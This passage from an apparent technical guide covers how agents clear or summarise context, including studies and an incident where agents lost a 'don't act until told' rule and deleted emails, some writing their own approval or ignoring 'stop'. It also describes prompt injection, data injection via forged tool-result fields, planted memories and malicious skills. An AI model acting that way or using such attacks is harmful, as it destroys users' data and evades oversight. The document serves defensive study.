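| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

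Masking roughly halved the cost for four of the five models, and summaries were no better overall despite being more complicated. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning solved significantly fewer problems under both methods, and its score fell 9 points with compaction.

Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the cost of a run. Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took an average of 52 turns with summarising, 44 with masking and 50 with no clearing. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary may hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. They didn't test this explanation directly, and with Qwen3-32B, masking rather than summarising lengthened the runs.

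The best window depends on the harness. A window of ten turns worked well in SWE-agent, the harness used for the main tests, but masking performed much worse with the same window in another harness, OpenHands. It matched compaction there only after the researchers widened the window to 58 turns. They think this is because SWE-agent deletes failed attempts with syntax errors from the history, while OpenHands keeps them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful information.

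They also combined the methods, masking old observations as the agent worked and summarising only after many more turns. On 50 problems, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. But the combination was less cost-efficient when they reused the settings from the separate tests, so a developer who uses both methods needs to retune the settings.

### An expense task with fewer tokens

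*Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit. Its GPT-5-based agent used Microsoft's business software to split hotel bills into separate items, such as room charges and taxes. A task counted as complete only if the items added up exactly to the bill's total. Each tool call returned the current state of a form, which took up 500 to 3,000 tokens, and a single task could accumulate over 150,000. A second model answered the agent's questions in place of a user.

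| Context | Tasks completed | Tokens for 50 tasks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1,481,000 | 14.6 hours |
| Last five tool calls and results | 79.0% | 535,000 | 5.4 hours |
| Last five, with a summary of the three before | 91.6% | 553,000 | 5.8 hours |

The middle row is closer to truncation than to masking, because it removes the agent's old requests along with their results. Over five runs of the 50 tasks, errors from using an outdated form state fell from 34 to 6, but cases where the agent stopped too early doubled from 9 to 18. In one example, the agent could no longer see how much of the bill remained and submitted the form with $195 missing. Adding the summary reduced early stops to 3 and outdated-state errors to 4.

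Keeping more history made little further difference. Keeping ten tool calls without a summary gave 80.0%, and summarising the entire earlier history gave 92.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved less than GPT-5, from 88.0% with the full history to 94.5% with the last five calls and a summary. With the shortened history, its runs used 37% fewer tokens but took 11.3 hours instead of 6.2.

The 95% interval for the third row, 87.5% to 94.4%, is well above the one for the second, 73.5% to 83.6%. But these intervals treat five attempts at the same 50 tasks as 250 separate tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger. The researchers all work for Microsoft and tested one kind of form-filling job, where nearly every old tool result described a form that had since changed.

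### More text or more steps?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *r*, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of *H* steps with probability

*P*(success) = *r*^*H*

An agent that gets 95% of steps right would finish 66% of eight-step tasks but only 19% of 32-step tasks, even if its context never became too long. Mittal argues that agents do worse on long tasks because of the number of steps, not the length of the context.

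To separate the two, Mittal gave models from six vendors simple tasks with up to 32 operations. In one, the model had to keep track of several account balances. The operations arrived in one of three ways:

- **Natural:** one operation per turn, with the full history in the context.
- **Compressed:** one operation per turn, with a carried-over state and only the recent history.
- **Padded:** all the operations in a single turn.

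Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% in the natural condition, 50% in the compressed condition and 33% in the padded condition. The difference between natural and compressed was highly significant, but the difference between natural and padded could easily be due to chance. The natural condition had the highest success rate at every length.

The experiment is good evidence that cutting history can do harm, but weaker evidence that length doesn't matter, because more operations also meant more text in both the natural and the padded conditions. A separate test of length would need to keep the number of operations constant and add irrelevant text. Even 32 short operations make a short context by current standards, so these tasks may never have reached the lengths at which context rot becomes serious.

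The formula is also only a rough guide. With Mittal's reported average reliability of 0.61 per step, it gives 2% success after eight steps, but Mittal projects 42%. Reliability probably varies widely between models and tasks, which the average doesn't show. The formula also assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, but during long runs it fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

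### Why the results differ

The studies differed in whether the agent could recover the information that was cleared. In Lodha and colleagues' task, the software kept every item the agent had entered, and the agent could reread the form to see the remaining amount. Similarly, a search agent can reopen a page, and a coding agent can reread a file. In Mittal's account task, the balances existed only in the conversation, so once the harness had dropped the earlier operations, the model had no way to check whether a balance it had carried forward was wrong.

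The cleared text also differed in how much of it had become obsolete. A form state from ten calls ago is usually wrong and takes up thousands of tokens. An operation such as a deposit takes up one line and affects every later balance. Clearing old form states therefore removes errors, whereas the agent still needs old deposits to work out the balance. Mittal applied compression only to the tasks where operations arrived one after another, not to the one where the agent chose its own tool calls. Mittal also used older and mostly weaker models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

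When Semenov and Dorofeev lowered the budget for structured eviction from over 120,000 tokens to about 50,000, accuracy didn't measurably change and the cost fell by up to two-thirds. But tasks took up to twice as long, because the agent went back over code it had already examined to recover cleared information. It could not have recovered information that existed only in the context.

Their main test compared structured eviction with fresh contexts. GPT-5.4 either worked through a whole benchmark in one session, with structured eviction and an 80,000-token budget, or started a new session for each task. On the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.0, it scored 68.25% in the single session and 68.40% with fresh ones. The scores on three other benchmarks differed by at most 3 points. The tasks were independent, so the agent lost nothing by forgetting earlier ones. Similarly, a shop's agent has no reason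 to keep one customer's refund in its context while it helps the next customer. A fresh context is simpler than structured eviction for this kind of work.

For tasks that build on each other, the evidence is a small case study. Semenov and Dorofeev had an agent add a feature to the Linux kernel and then a second feature that used the first. With compaction, the summary described what the first feature did but left out details of the code, so the agent had to look them up again. With structured eviction, those details were still in the context. Across three such projects, structured eviction cost 23% less. However, the agent with structured eviction later got stuck in a loop and needed human help, and the study ran each method only once per project.

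### Clearing controls in model APIs

Developers don't have to write these policies themselves. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that has the company's servers clear old tool results before the model receives the request. The developer's own copy of the history stays complete.

| Control | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| trigger | 100,000 input tokens | Sets the size at which clearing starts |
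| keep | 3 tool uses | Sets how many recent results stay |
| clear_at_least | None | Skips clearing if it would remove fewer tokens than this |
| exclude_tools | None | Lists tools whose results always stay |
| clear_tool_inputs | Off | Also clears the agent's requests |

With the defaults, this is observation masking that starts only when the context is large. Three results is a narrow window compared with the five to 58 in the studies above, so a developer should test wider ones. The shop could exclude the results of the tool that reads the refund rules from clearing. No setting exempts only failed calls, but the shop could exclude the whole payment tool. Anthropic also offers a memory tool. When a developer uses both features, the model receives a warning before clearing begins so that it can save important information to a file.

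The clear_at_least control exists because clearing makes the provider redo its computation for everything after the change, which can raise the bill. Suppose reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the harness removes *x* tokens, and *y* tokens come after the change. The next call costs an extra 0.9*y*, and each call saves 0.1*x*, so clearing pays for itself after

*n* = 9*y* / *x*

calls. Removing 5,000 tokens with 60,000 after them takes 108 calls to pay off, while removing 50,000 with 15,000 after them takes three. (This ignores any extra charge for storing the new version.) Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, therefore ask whether tools that shorten a coding agent's context lower the actual bill without reducing success or lengthening the run. In a study of agents that analyse data, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that compaction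 kept the prompts small but not the bill.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offer compaction. OpenAI lets developers set a token threshold that triggers it automatically, request it at a chosen moment, or send the history to a separate service that returns a shorter version. The result includes an encrypted item that the model can use but people can't read, so a developer can't check whether it mentions the closed card. If a developer adds a tool mid-conversation, automatic compaction keeps it available, but after compaction at a chosen moment the developer has to supply the tool again.

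Compaction is a bad way to store a long exact list. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether a particular item was in the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size. This is another reason for the refund tool to check the shop's database for earlier refunds.

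### Keeping failed attempts visible

An agent has reason to keep a record of what didn't work, because the model remembers nothing between calls. Deleting both a failed action and its result returns the context to its earlier state, so if the model had a 70% chance of trying the closed card the first time, it has the same chance of trying it again. Masking the result leaves the request but hides why it failed, so the agent may still repeat the request or try a small variation.

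In the masking experiments on search agents, the share of failed attempts to open a page rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 20.4% to 24.6% for Qwen3.5-9B when the harness masked old error messages along with everything else. The test used 100 questions and measured only this kind of error.

Seeing past attempts may also help an agent find better ideas. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), agents repeatedly tried to improve a solution. A method called folding showed them more of their past attempts than the ordinary harness did, while using about 12,100 tokens instead of 18,400. After the first tenth of the run, 12.0% of attempts with folding beat every earlier one, compared with 10.2% for the ordinary harness and 9.7% for compaction. This suggests that a short record of many attempts can be more useful than a long record of a few, though it doesn't show whether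 the agents repeated fewer failures.

Clearing some failures can also help. SWE-agent removes attempts with syntax errors once the agent has retried, and it performed well with a short window. A corrected typing mistake teaches the agent little about the task. A long series of failures may also lead a model to continue in the same way, as some models did when they inherited another agent's history. Failures can also go out of date. A payment that failed because a server was down may succeed an hour later.

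A short entry can preserve what the agent learned in less text. Under Anthropic's default summary instructions, a summary should include the approaches that didn't work and why, so that the agent doesn't repeat them in the next context. In the refund example, the harness could replace step 5 with "10:20, card refund failed, card permanently closed, use another method". If the cause had been a timeout, the entry could instead be "10:20, no reply from the payment company, check whether the refund went through before trying again".

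## Rules lost when the history is summarised

When a model summarises an agent's history, it can leave out rules that still apply. Suppose a manager gives a shop's agent 300 refund requests and asks it to list the ones worth paying, but to pay nothing until the manager approves the list. After 150 requests the context is full, so the harness has a model summarise the work. The summary records that the agent has reviewed 150 requests, that 90 look valid and that request 151 is next. This is accurate, but it omits the rule about approval. The next model call has a payment tool, 90 requests that look valid and no rule against paying them. If the manager then writes "carry on", the agent may start issuing refunds it would have withheld before the summary.

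This kind of rule is easy to leave out of a summary because it isn't a step in the work. The manager stated it once, at the start, and the agent obeyed it by not paying, so no later action or result in the history points to it. Several researchers have tested for this by compacting a history that contains a rule and checking whether the agent then breaks it. They tested whole instructions, not null fields.

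### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 this apparently happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue describes asking OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The same workflow had run safely on a test inbox for weeks, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

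The compaction explanation is Yue's own inference. When someone suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had searched for such instructions and deleted the ones she found, but might have missed one (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). The screenshots also show the agent running more commands after Yue wrote "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything". Compaction can't explain why the agent kept going after these new messages, though the harness may not yet have passed them to the model.

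### Re-creating the incident

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a controlled experiment. Their agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It had to suggest which emails to delete from a mailbox of 460, but not delete any until told to. The harness compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. The researchers collected 20 runs up to that point and continued each one five times from its summary, using messages such as "Keep going." that did not give permission to delete anything.

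The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted some in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. Only 5 of the 20 summaries still contained the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations whose summary lacked the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%). Because the continuations share 20 summaries, these percentages are less certain than they would be with 100 separate runs.

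When the instruction was repeated in the first message after compaction, the number of continuations in which the agent deleted emails fell from 30 to 13. It may not have reached zero partly because a summary can also change the description of the task. In one session, the summary described a request for suggestions as a job to delete promotional emails and spam, which contradicts the restored rule. In some of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own statement of approval, or asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time.

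### Seven models and nine rules

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a broader test. Each of its nine tasks has three stages:

1. An early message states a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company.
2. A series of harmless tasks makes the history longer, and the harness compacts it.
3. The user asks for something that breaks the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer.

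The final request includes everything the agent needs to carry it out, so missing information, such as an address, doesn't explain a refusal. A program grades the tool call, for example by checking the recipient's domain, and ignores the agent's stated intentions. Chen ran each task three times with seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total. The table shows how often each model took the prohibited action in three of the conditions.

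| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

All the models obeyed the rule in every run while it was visible. After compaction, they broke it nearly two-thirds as often overall as when no rule had been stated. DeepSeek had more violations after compaction (16 of 27 runs) than with no rule at all (10 of 27). Chen attributes this difference to summaries that present the coming task as normal, but it could be chance.

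Chen then had a language model judge whether each compacted context still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% in the 90 episodes where the rule remained and 38% in the 315 where it was missing. These episodes cover five of the models, and some had hostile text in the context. Three other judges rechecked 81 episodes, and by their majority vote the rates were 0% and 40%.

### Ruling out length and the acting model

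Compaction usually happens in long sessions, so the agent might break rules because of the session's length. To test this, Chen gave GLM-5.1 an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens that still contained the rule, and the model never broke it. When given a summary without the rule, the model broke it in 60% of runs. Adding the rule back to the same summary reduced this to 0%. Only the rule differed between the two summaries, so its absence caused the violations. The length test is weaker evidence because 5,900 tokens is very short by current standards.

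Another experiment used different models to write the summary and to act on it. Each cell shows the violation rate over 15 runs.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record in the main test came mostly from its summaries. When it acted on a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, it broke the rule about half the time. Chen concludes that violations depend on the model that summarises, not the one that acts. The table supports the first claim better than the second, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of runs when DeepSeek acted and 33% when Claude did. A team that uses a cheap model for summaries should test that model too, even if the acting model follows rules well.

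### Organisation-specific rules and general norms

Five of the nine rules were ordinary company policies, and four were safety norms that models tend to follow without being told. The table shows the increase in violations after compaction, in percentage points.

| Prohibited action | Kind of rule | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing in a language other than English | Company policy | 67 |
| Emailing outside the company | Company policy | 62 |
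| Sending a status report by email | Company policy | 43 |
| Spending more than $100 | Company policy | 43 |
| Deploying outside the approved region | Company policy | 33 |
| Deleting a production database | Safety norm | 14 |
| Reading a secret key | Safety norm | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| Turning off audit logging | Safety norm | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for company policies and 6 for safety norms. Training has taught the models not to reveal social security numbers, so they still refuse when the rule is gone, but it doesn't cover one shop's rule about photos. A safety test that covers only general norms could therefore miss most of this problem.

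The location of the rule also matters. With three models and the five company policies, violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a stored memory and 33 when it was in a tool result. They didn't rise when it was in the system message, because the harness preserved that message and compacted only the rest. The simplest precaution is to put permanent rules in the system prompt, after confirming that the harness preserves it. This doesn't help with a rule that a user types mid-session, as Yue did.

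### Tight summaries and other limits

Chen kept the summaries short so that including a rule meant leaving something else out. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that contained the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Many real harnesses write summaries longer than 300 words, so the 30% in the main test probably overstates their risk from a single compaction. But real sessions often go through several compactions, and in a separate test violations reached 78% after four.

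The other main limits are the small number of runs per model and the use of simulated tools. Chen also tested the context managers of three widely used agent frameworks. With DeepSeek, violation rates were 65%, 95% and 100%, but each figure comes from only 20 runs, and DeepSeek was one of the two models that did worst in the main test. Chen also found that people who can place text in an agent's context can deliberately cause the agent to lose a rule.

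A missing rule does harm only if something leads the agent towards the prohibited action. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models neutral requests, such as resolving a support ticket. None proposed a forbidden action in 90 runs, although the rule was missing or damaged in some of those runs. Chen's users asked for the forbidden action directly, and in the inbox test deleting emails was the obvious next step. The rules most worth protecting are therefore those that forbid something the agent will probably have a reason to do.

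### How many rules survive in longer work

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on jobs that ran for hours. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, despite explicit instructions to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, so newer models may do better still. The researchers couldn't show that the missing rules led to cheating, because the cheating they observed began before the first compaction.

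They also examined 44 real coding sessions where users had given 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the requirements from its files, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation. Coding benchmarks mostly score the finished product, so scores can stay high even when summaries lose these instructions.

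Wang and colleagues found a lower survival rate when they inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summarising methods they tested preserved only 17% of the rules on average, though most of the summarising models were small and the rules often had nothing to do with the surrounding text. Emphasising a rule made it more likely to survive, but never likely enough to rely on.

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) repeatedly applied Claude Code's summarising prompt to 20 real sets of agent instructions, halving the text each round. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53% of the safety rules survived one round and 10% survived five. If each round had preserved 53% of the remaining rules, only 4% would have survived all five, so rules that survive the first summary seem somewhat more likely to survive later ones. The study tested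 the prompt but not Claude Code itself, which, according to Anthropic, reloads most of its startup content, such as instruction files, after summarising the history.

### Pinning

Pinning means keeping a rule outside compaction and restoring it word for word afterwards. Reloading an instruction file is a simple form of it. A harness can do the same for rules that come up in conversation:

1. When a user states a lasting rule, the harness copies the exact words into a separate store.
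2. When the context is full, the harness compacts the rest of the history.
3. The harness adds the rules from the store to the new context.
4. Before the next model call, it checks that every rule is there.

For the manager's instruction, the store could contain this entry:

```json
{"id": "R1", "rule": "Pay nothing until I have approved the list.",
 "from": "manager", "stated_at": "2026-12-03T09:02Z",
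 "ends": "when the manager approves the list"}
```

The harness should always copy pinned rules from the store, not from the previous context, where a summary may already have changed the wording. It can check the copy without a model by comparing the text character by character. The "ends" field matters because a pinned rule can go out of date. For example, if the entry stays after the manager approves the list, the agent may refuse to pay valid refunds.

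Deciding which sentences are rules is harder than restoring them. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each user message for instructions that would still apply several turns later, even after an unrelated question. This preserved 90% to 95% of the rules. The model that received them then chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of two-option questions, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing. The small model missed about 12% of rules about what the agent may do, a higher share than for any other kind, and these rules matter most for payments and deletions.

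Some rules are worded as facts. "The customer's card is closed" means the agent shouldn't send money to that card. Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote 50 safety rules in several grammatical forms. GPT-5.4-mini recognised every rule worded as a command but only 62% of those worded as statements of fact. The researchers therefore recommend asking whether some action would become unsafe if the line were missing. Details the agent can look up again, such as the steps for a bank transfer, don't need pinning.

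In Chen's tests, pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning didn't make the agents refuse more legitimate requests. In a test with permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing someone inside the company, agents completed 99% of the tasks when the rule was pinned and 90% when it stayed in its original place in an uncompacted history.

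Chen also reports that pinning can't protect an expectation nobody has stated, because the harness needs a rule to quote. A recent message that falsely claimed the operator had withdrawn the pinned rule raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rule as one the conversation couldn't override only reduced this to 10%, because the model can't verify from text alone who wrote a message.

Pinned rules can also take up more space than is reserved for them. Chen's agents still obeyed the relevant rule when it was pinned among 15 others, but a large company could have hundreds. Santos-Grueiro tested sets of rules that sometimes exceeded the available space. With ordinary pinning, the agent continued with an incomplete set and no warning in 25 of 48 cases. Adding a check that stopped the agent unless the complete set fitted reduced this to zero. However, the agent then stops in those 25 cases,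 and someone has to shorten the rules or make more room.

Restoring a rule doesn't repair a summary that contradicts it. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) suggest having a model check after compaction whether each pinned rule still holds in the summary. If any rule doesn't, ordinary code would block or repair the summary. This might catch a summary that changes an instruction to suggest deletions into an instruction to make them, although the checking model can make mistakes.

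### Enforcing the rule in code

A pinned rule works only if the model follows it. In the inbox test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations after the user repeated the rule. Anthropic describes Claude Code's instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and recommends a hook for blocking an action regardless of what the model decides. A hook is a program that the harness runs at a set point, here before each tool call. For the manager's rule, the hook would look for an approval in the shop's database and reject any refund without one. Summarising the history can't remove this check because it runs outside the context.

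*LEANGUARD* (2026) tested checks that block forbidden tool calls, using five Qwen models on customer service tasks. Agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checks and none with them. The share of tasks they completed didn't change significantly, provided that a blocked agent received the rule it had broken and a hint. Agents that received only a refusal repeated their attempts more often. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking can also help an agent finish its task, because some forbidden actions leave the data in a state the agent can't recover from.

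Code can enforce only what it can check. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists several difficulties, including irreversible actions and rules whose conditions need fallible judgement. The shop's rules vary in how far code can check them.

| Rule | What code can check | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing until the manager approves the list | Whether an approval exists | Not telling customers that the refund is certain |
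| Require a photo of the damage | Whether the customer attached a photo | Whether the photo shows the damage |
| Never blame the customer for the damage | Very little | Nearly everything |

The first rule, like the approval limit, belongs both in code and in the context, but the last rule can only be pinned in the context. Many teams haven't added checks even where they could. Shah and Kathrotia cite an earlier study of instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

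### Cleared reasoning in Claude Code

An agent can also lose the reasons for what it has done. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the history, so the model can see in later calls why it made an edit or chose a tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault in spring 2026 that removed this reasoning. On 26 March the company released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The provider's saved computation would have expired by then, so clearing the text would make resuming cheaper.

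Because of a bug, the harness instead cleared old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind its current work disappeared. The agent kept working, but users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Changing the history every turn also prevented the reuse of earlier computation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

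Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after taking more than a week to find the cause. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Anthropic published no measurement of the damage. Two other changes, a lower default level of reasoning and an instruction to write less, also reduced quality during the same period, so not every complaint was due to the lost reasoning.

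Salle and colleagues tested a milder version, removing earlier reasoning just before each summary. GPT-5.4's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's did not. Opus 4.6 was one of the models affected by the Claude Code bug, but that bug removed reasoning on every turn and left no summary in its place. A harness that clears reasoning can limit the damage by first having the agent write down each important decision and the reason for it, such as "left request 88 off the list because the customer's photo shows a different cup".

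## Context as an attack surface

An agent can lose a rule by accident, such as when a summary omits it. An outsider can also write text that seems to cancel the rule, like the false withdrawal notice in Chen's tests. The text alone doesn't show whether such a claim is genuine.

Accidental and hostile material can both mislead an agent because the model has to infer what its context means from text that other people or programs may have written. The refund agent has to infer what a null approval limit means, and whether a customer's note is a fact, a request or a rule, and how much authority its writer has. Researchers have tested hostile text on agents directly, mostly in simulated offices and banks, but those tests did not use null fields.

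In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field, and badly written software runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token from all the text so far, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them.

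Attacks differ from accidents because the attacker can try again. Suppose a certain kind of text misleads an agent in 1 of 100 runs on average. A shop might accept that rate for a leftover field, but an attacker who sends 100 emails containing such text has a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The attacker can also choose the wording that works best.

### Who can write to the context

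A developer can start by listing each source of text, who can write to it, how long the text stays and what it can affect. For the shop's agent, the list might look like this.

| Source | Who can write to it | How long it stays | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | Until someone edits it | Every action |
| Tool names and descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | While the tool is installed | Which tools the agent picks and how it uses them |
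| Skills and instruction files | The team, or the publisher of a skill the team installs | Until someone removes them | Every task that loads them |
| Chat messages | Any customer | Until the harness clears them | The customer's own requests |
| Generated fields, such as an order's total | The shop's software | Until the harness clears them | Any action that uses the value |
| Free text, such as notes, emails and web pages | Customers and strangers | Until the harness clears it | It should only supply facts, but may affect any action |
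| Summaries | A model that has read all of the above | The rest of the session | Every later step |
| Memories | A model, or other software that can edit the memory files | Until something deletes them | Later sessions and other tasks |

One tool result can contain both generated fields and free text. In the record of order 5512, the shop's software writes the status and the total, but the customer writes the note.

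Tools and searches also bring in outside text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that each data source, tool and memory gives attackers another way in. Web search can add hostile text to the prompt, and a misleading tool description can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool.

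Skills are a particular concern because strangers can write them and agents give them a lot of authority. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major community marketplaces require no security review, and that agents treat a skill's text as instructions from their operator. The user approves a skill once, and the approval persists. The paper cites a scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, though a vulnerability isn't proof of bad intent. It also cites a malicious campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations. Some platforms run skills in isolation, while others give them the user's full access to the computer.

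### Instructions, forged data and planted memories

The same customer note could carry three different attacks.

| Attack | What the note contains | The agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A request to refund every order on the account | It follows the request as if the shop had made it |
| Data injection | Text that resembles an approval from the manager | It pays a refund the manager never approved |
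| Planted memory | A statement that this customer never needs to send photos | It stores the statement and skips the photo check next month |

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give formal definitions of the first two. They call the first "instruction injection" and use "indirect prompt injection" for both. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *D*ₜ the trusted data that its tools generate, *D*ᵤ the untrusted data that outsiders can write, and *D*ₐ the attacker's text. The attacker can add text only to the untrusted data, which becomes *D*ᵤ‖*D*ₐ. Instruction injection succeeds when the model behaves almost as if the text had been part of its instructions:

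LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ‖*D*ₐ)) ≈ LLM(*I*‖*D*ₐ, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ))

Data injection succeeds when the model behaves almost as if the text had been part of the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ‖*D*ₐ)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ‖*D*ₐ, *D*ᵤ))

After a data injection, the agent continues with the user's task. It reviews the claim, finds what looks like the manager's approval and pays. A monitor that checks for strange instructions or unexpected actions may therefore detect nothing.

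An attacker can do harm without imitating trusted data. An invoice with a false bank account number is harmful even if the agent knows who sent it, because the agent needs an account number and the invoice supplies one. Data injection in the broader sense includes such falsehoods, but the formal definition covers only text that the model mistakes for trusted data.

A planted memory can contain an instruction or a false fact. Unlike an outdated memory, it was never true, and it can influence the agent long after the attacker has gone. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by the security non-profit OWASP, describes a case that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. Malicious material from one software project could reach the agent's memory and its global settings for hooks, and from there affect other projects and later sessions, even after the computer restarted.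 At the time, stored memories were part of Claude Code's system prompt, which gave them high authority. Anthropic removed them from the system prompt after Cisco reported the problem. OWASP's list of the most critical risks for agents includes "Memory & Context Poisoning".

### Forged records in tool results

Choi and colleagues' study, from July 2026, first tested six models without an agent around them. The models answered simple questions about tool results, such as who had written a comment or how many events were in a calendar. In the attacked versions, a field that outsiders could write to contained text that imitated a trusted part of the result. The models mistook the imitation for several kinds of trusted data:

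- the sender and subject of an email
- the author of a comment on a software project
- the identification number of a file or calendar event
- the status and average score of a paper under review
- the identification number of a button on a web page

When the results were in JSON, between 31.3% and 43.3% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. For descriptions of web pages, the range was 33.3% to 100%. A conventional program would have read the same JSON correctly, because it follows exact rules about where each field begins and ends. A model only estimates the structure, so an imperfect imitation of that structure can be enough for an attack to succeed.

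The researchers also found the weakness in real products. Web agents could click the wrong button, and coding agents could accept a false author's name or a record of a tool call they had never made. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

The researchers then tested defences on an agent with GPT-5.2, using 96 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel booking and office work. They tried 935 existing instruction injections and 108 new data injections. The instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence, and at most 0.7% of the time with any defence. The table gives the results for data injection.

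| Defence | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| A filter that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| A second model that checks actions against the user's request | 45.4% |
| A plan made before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% |
| A separate model that reads untrusted data | 25.0% |
| The same, with rules on where data may go | 23.1% |
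| Rules on what each tool will accept | 22.2% |
| A separate model, with strict tracking of every influence | 0% |

The filter caught 326 of the instruction injections but none of the data injections. The second model allowed 94 of the 108 attacks, and only one of its 14 warnings identified the forged data as the problem. These defences are meant to detect when an agent stops doing what the user asked, and a data injection doesn't cause that.

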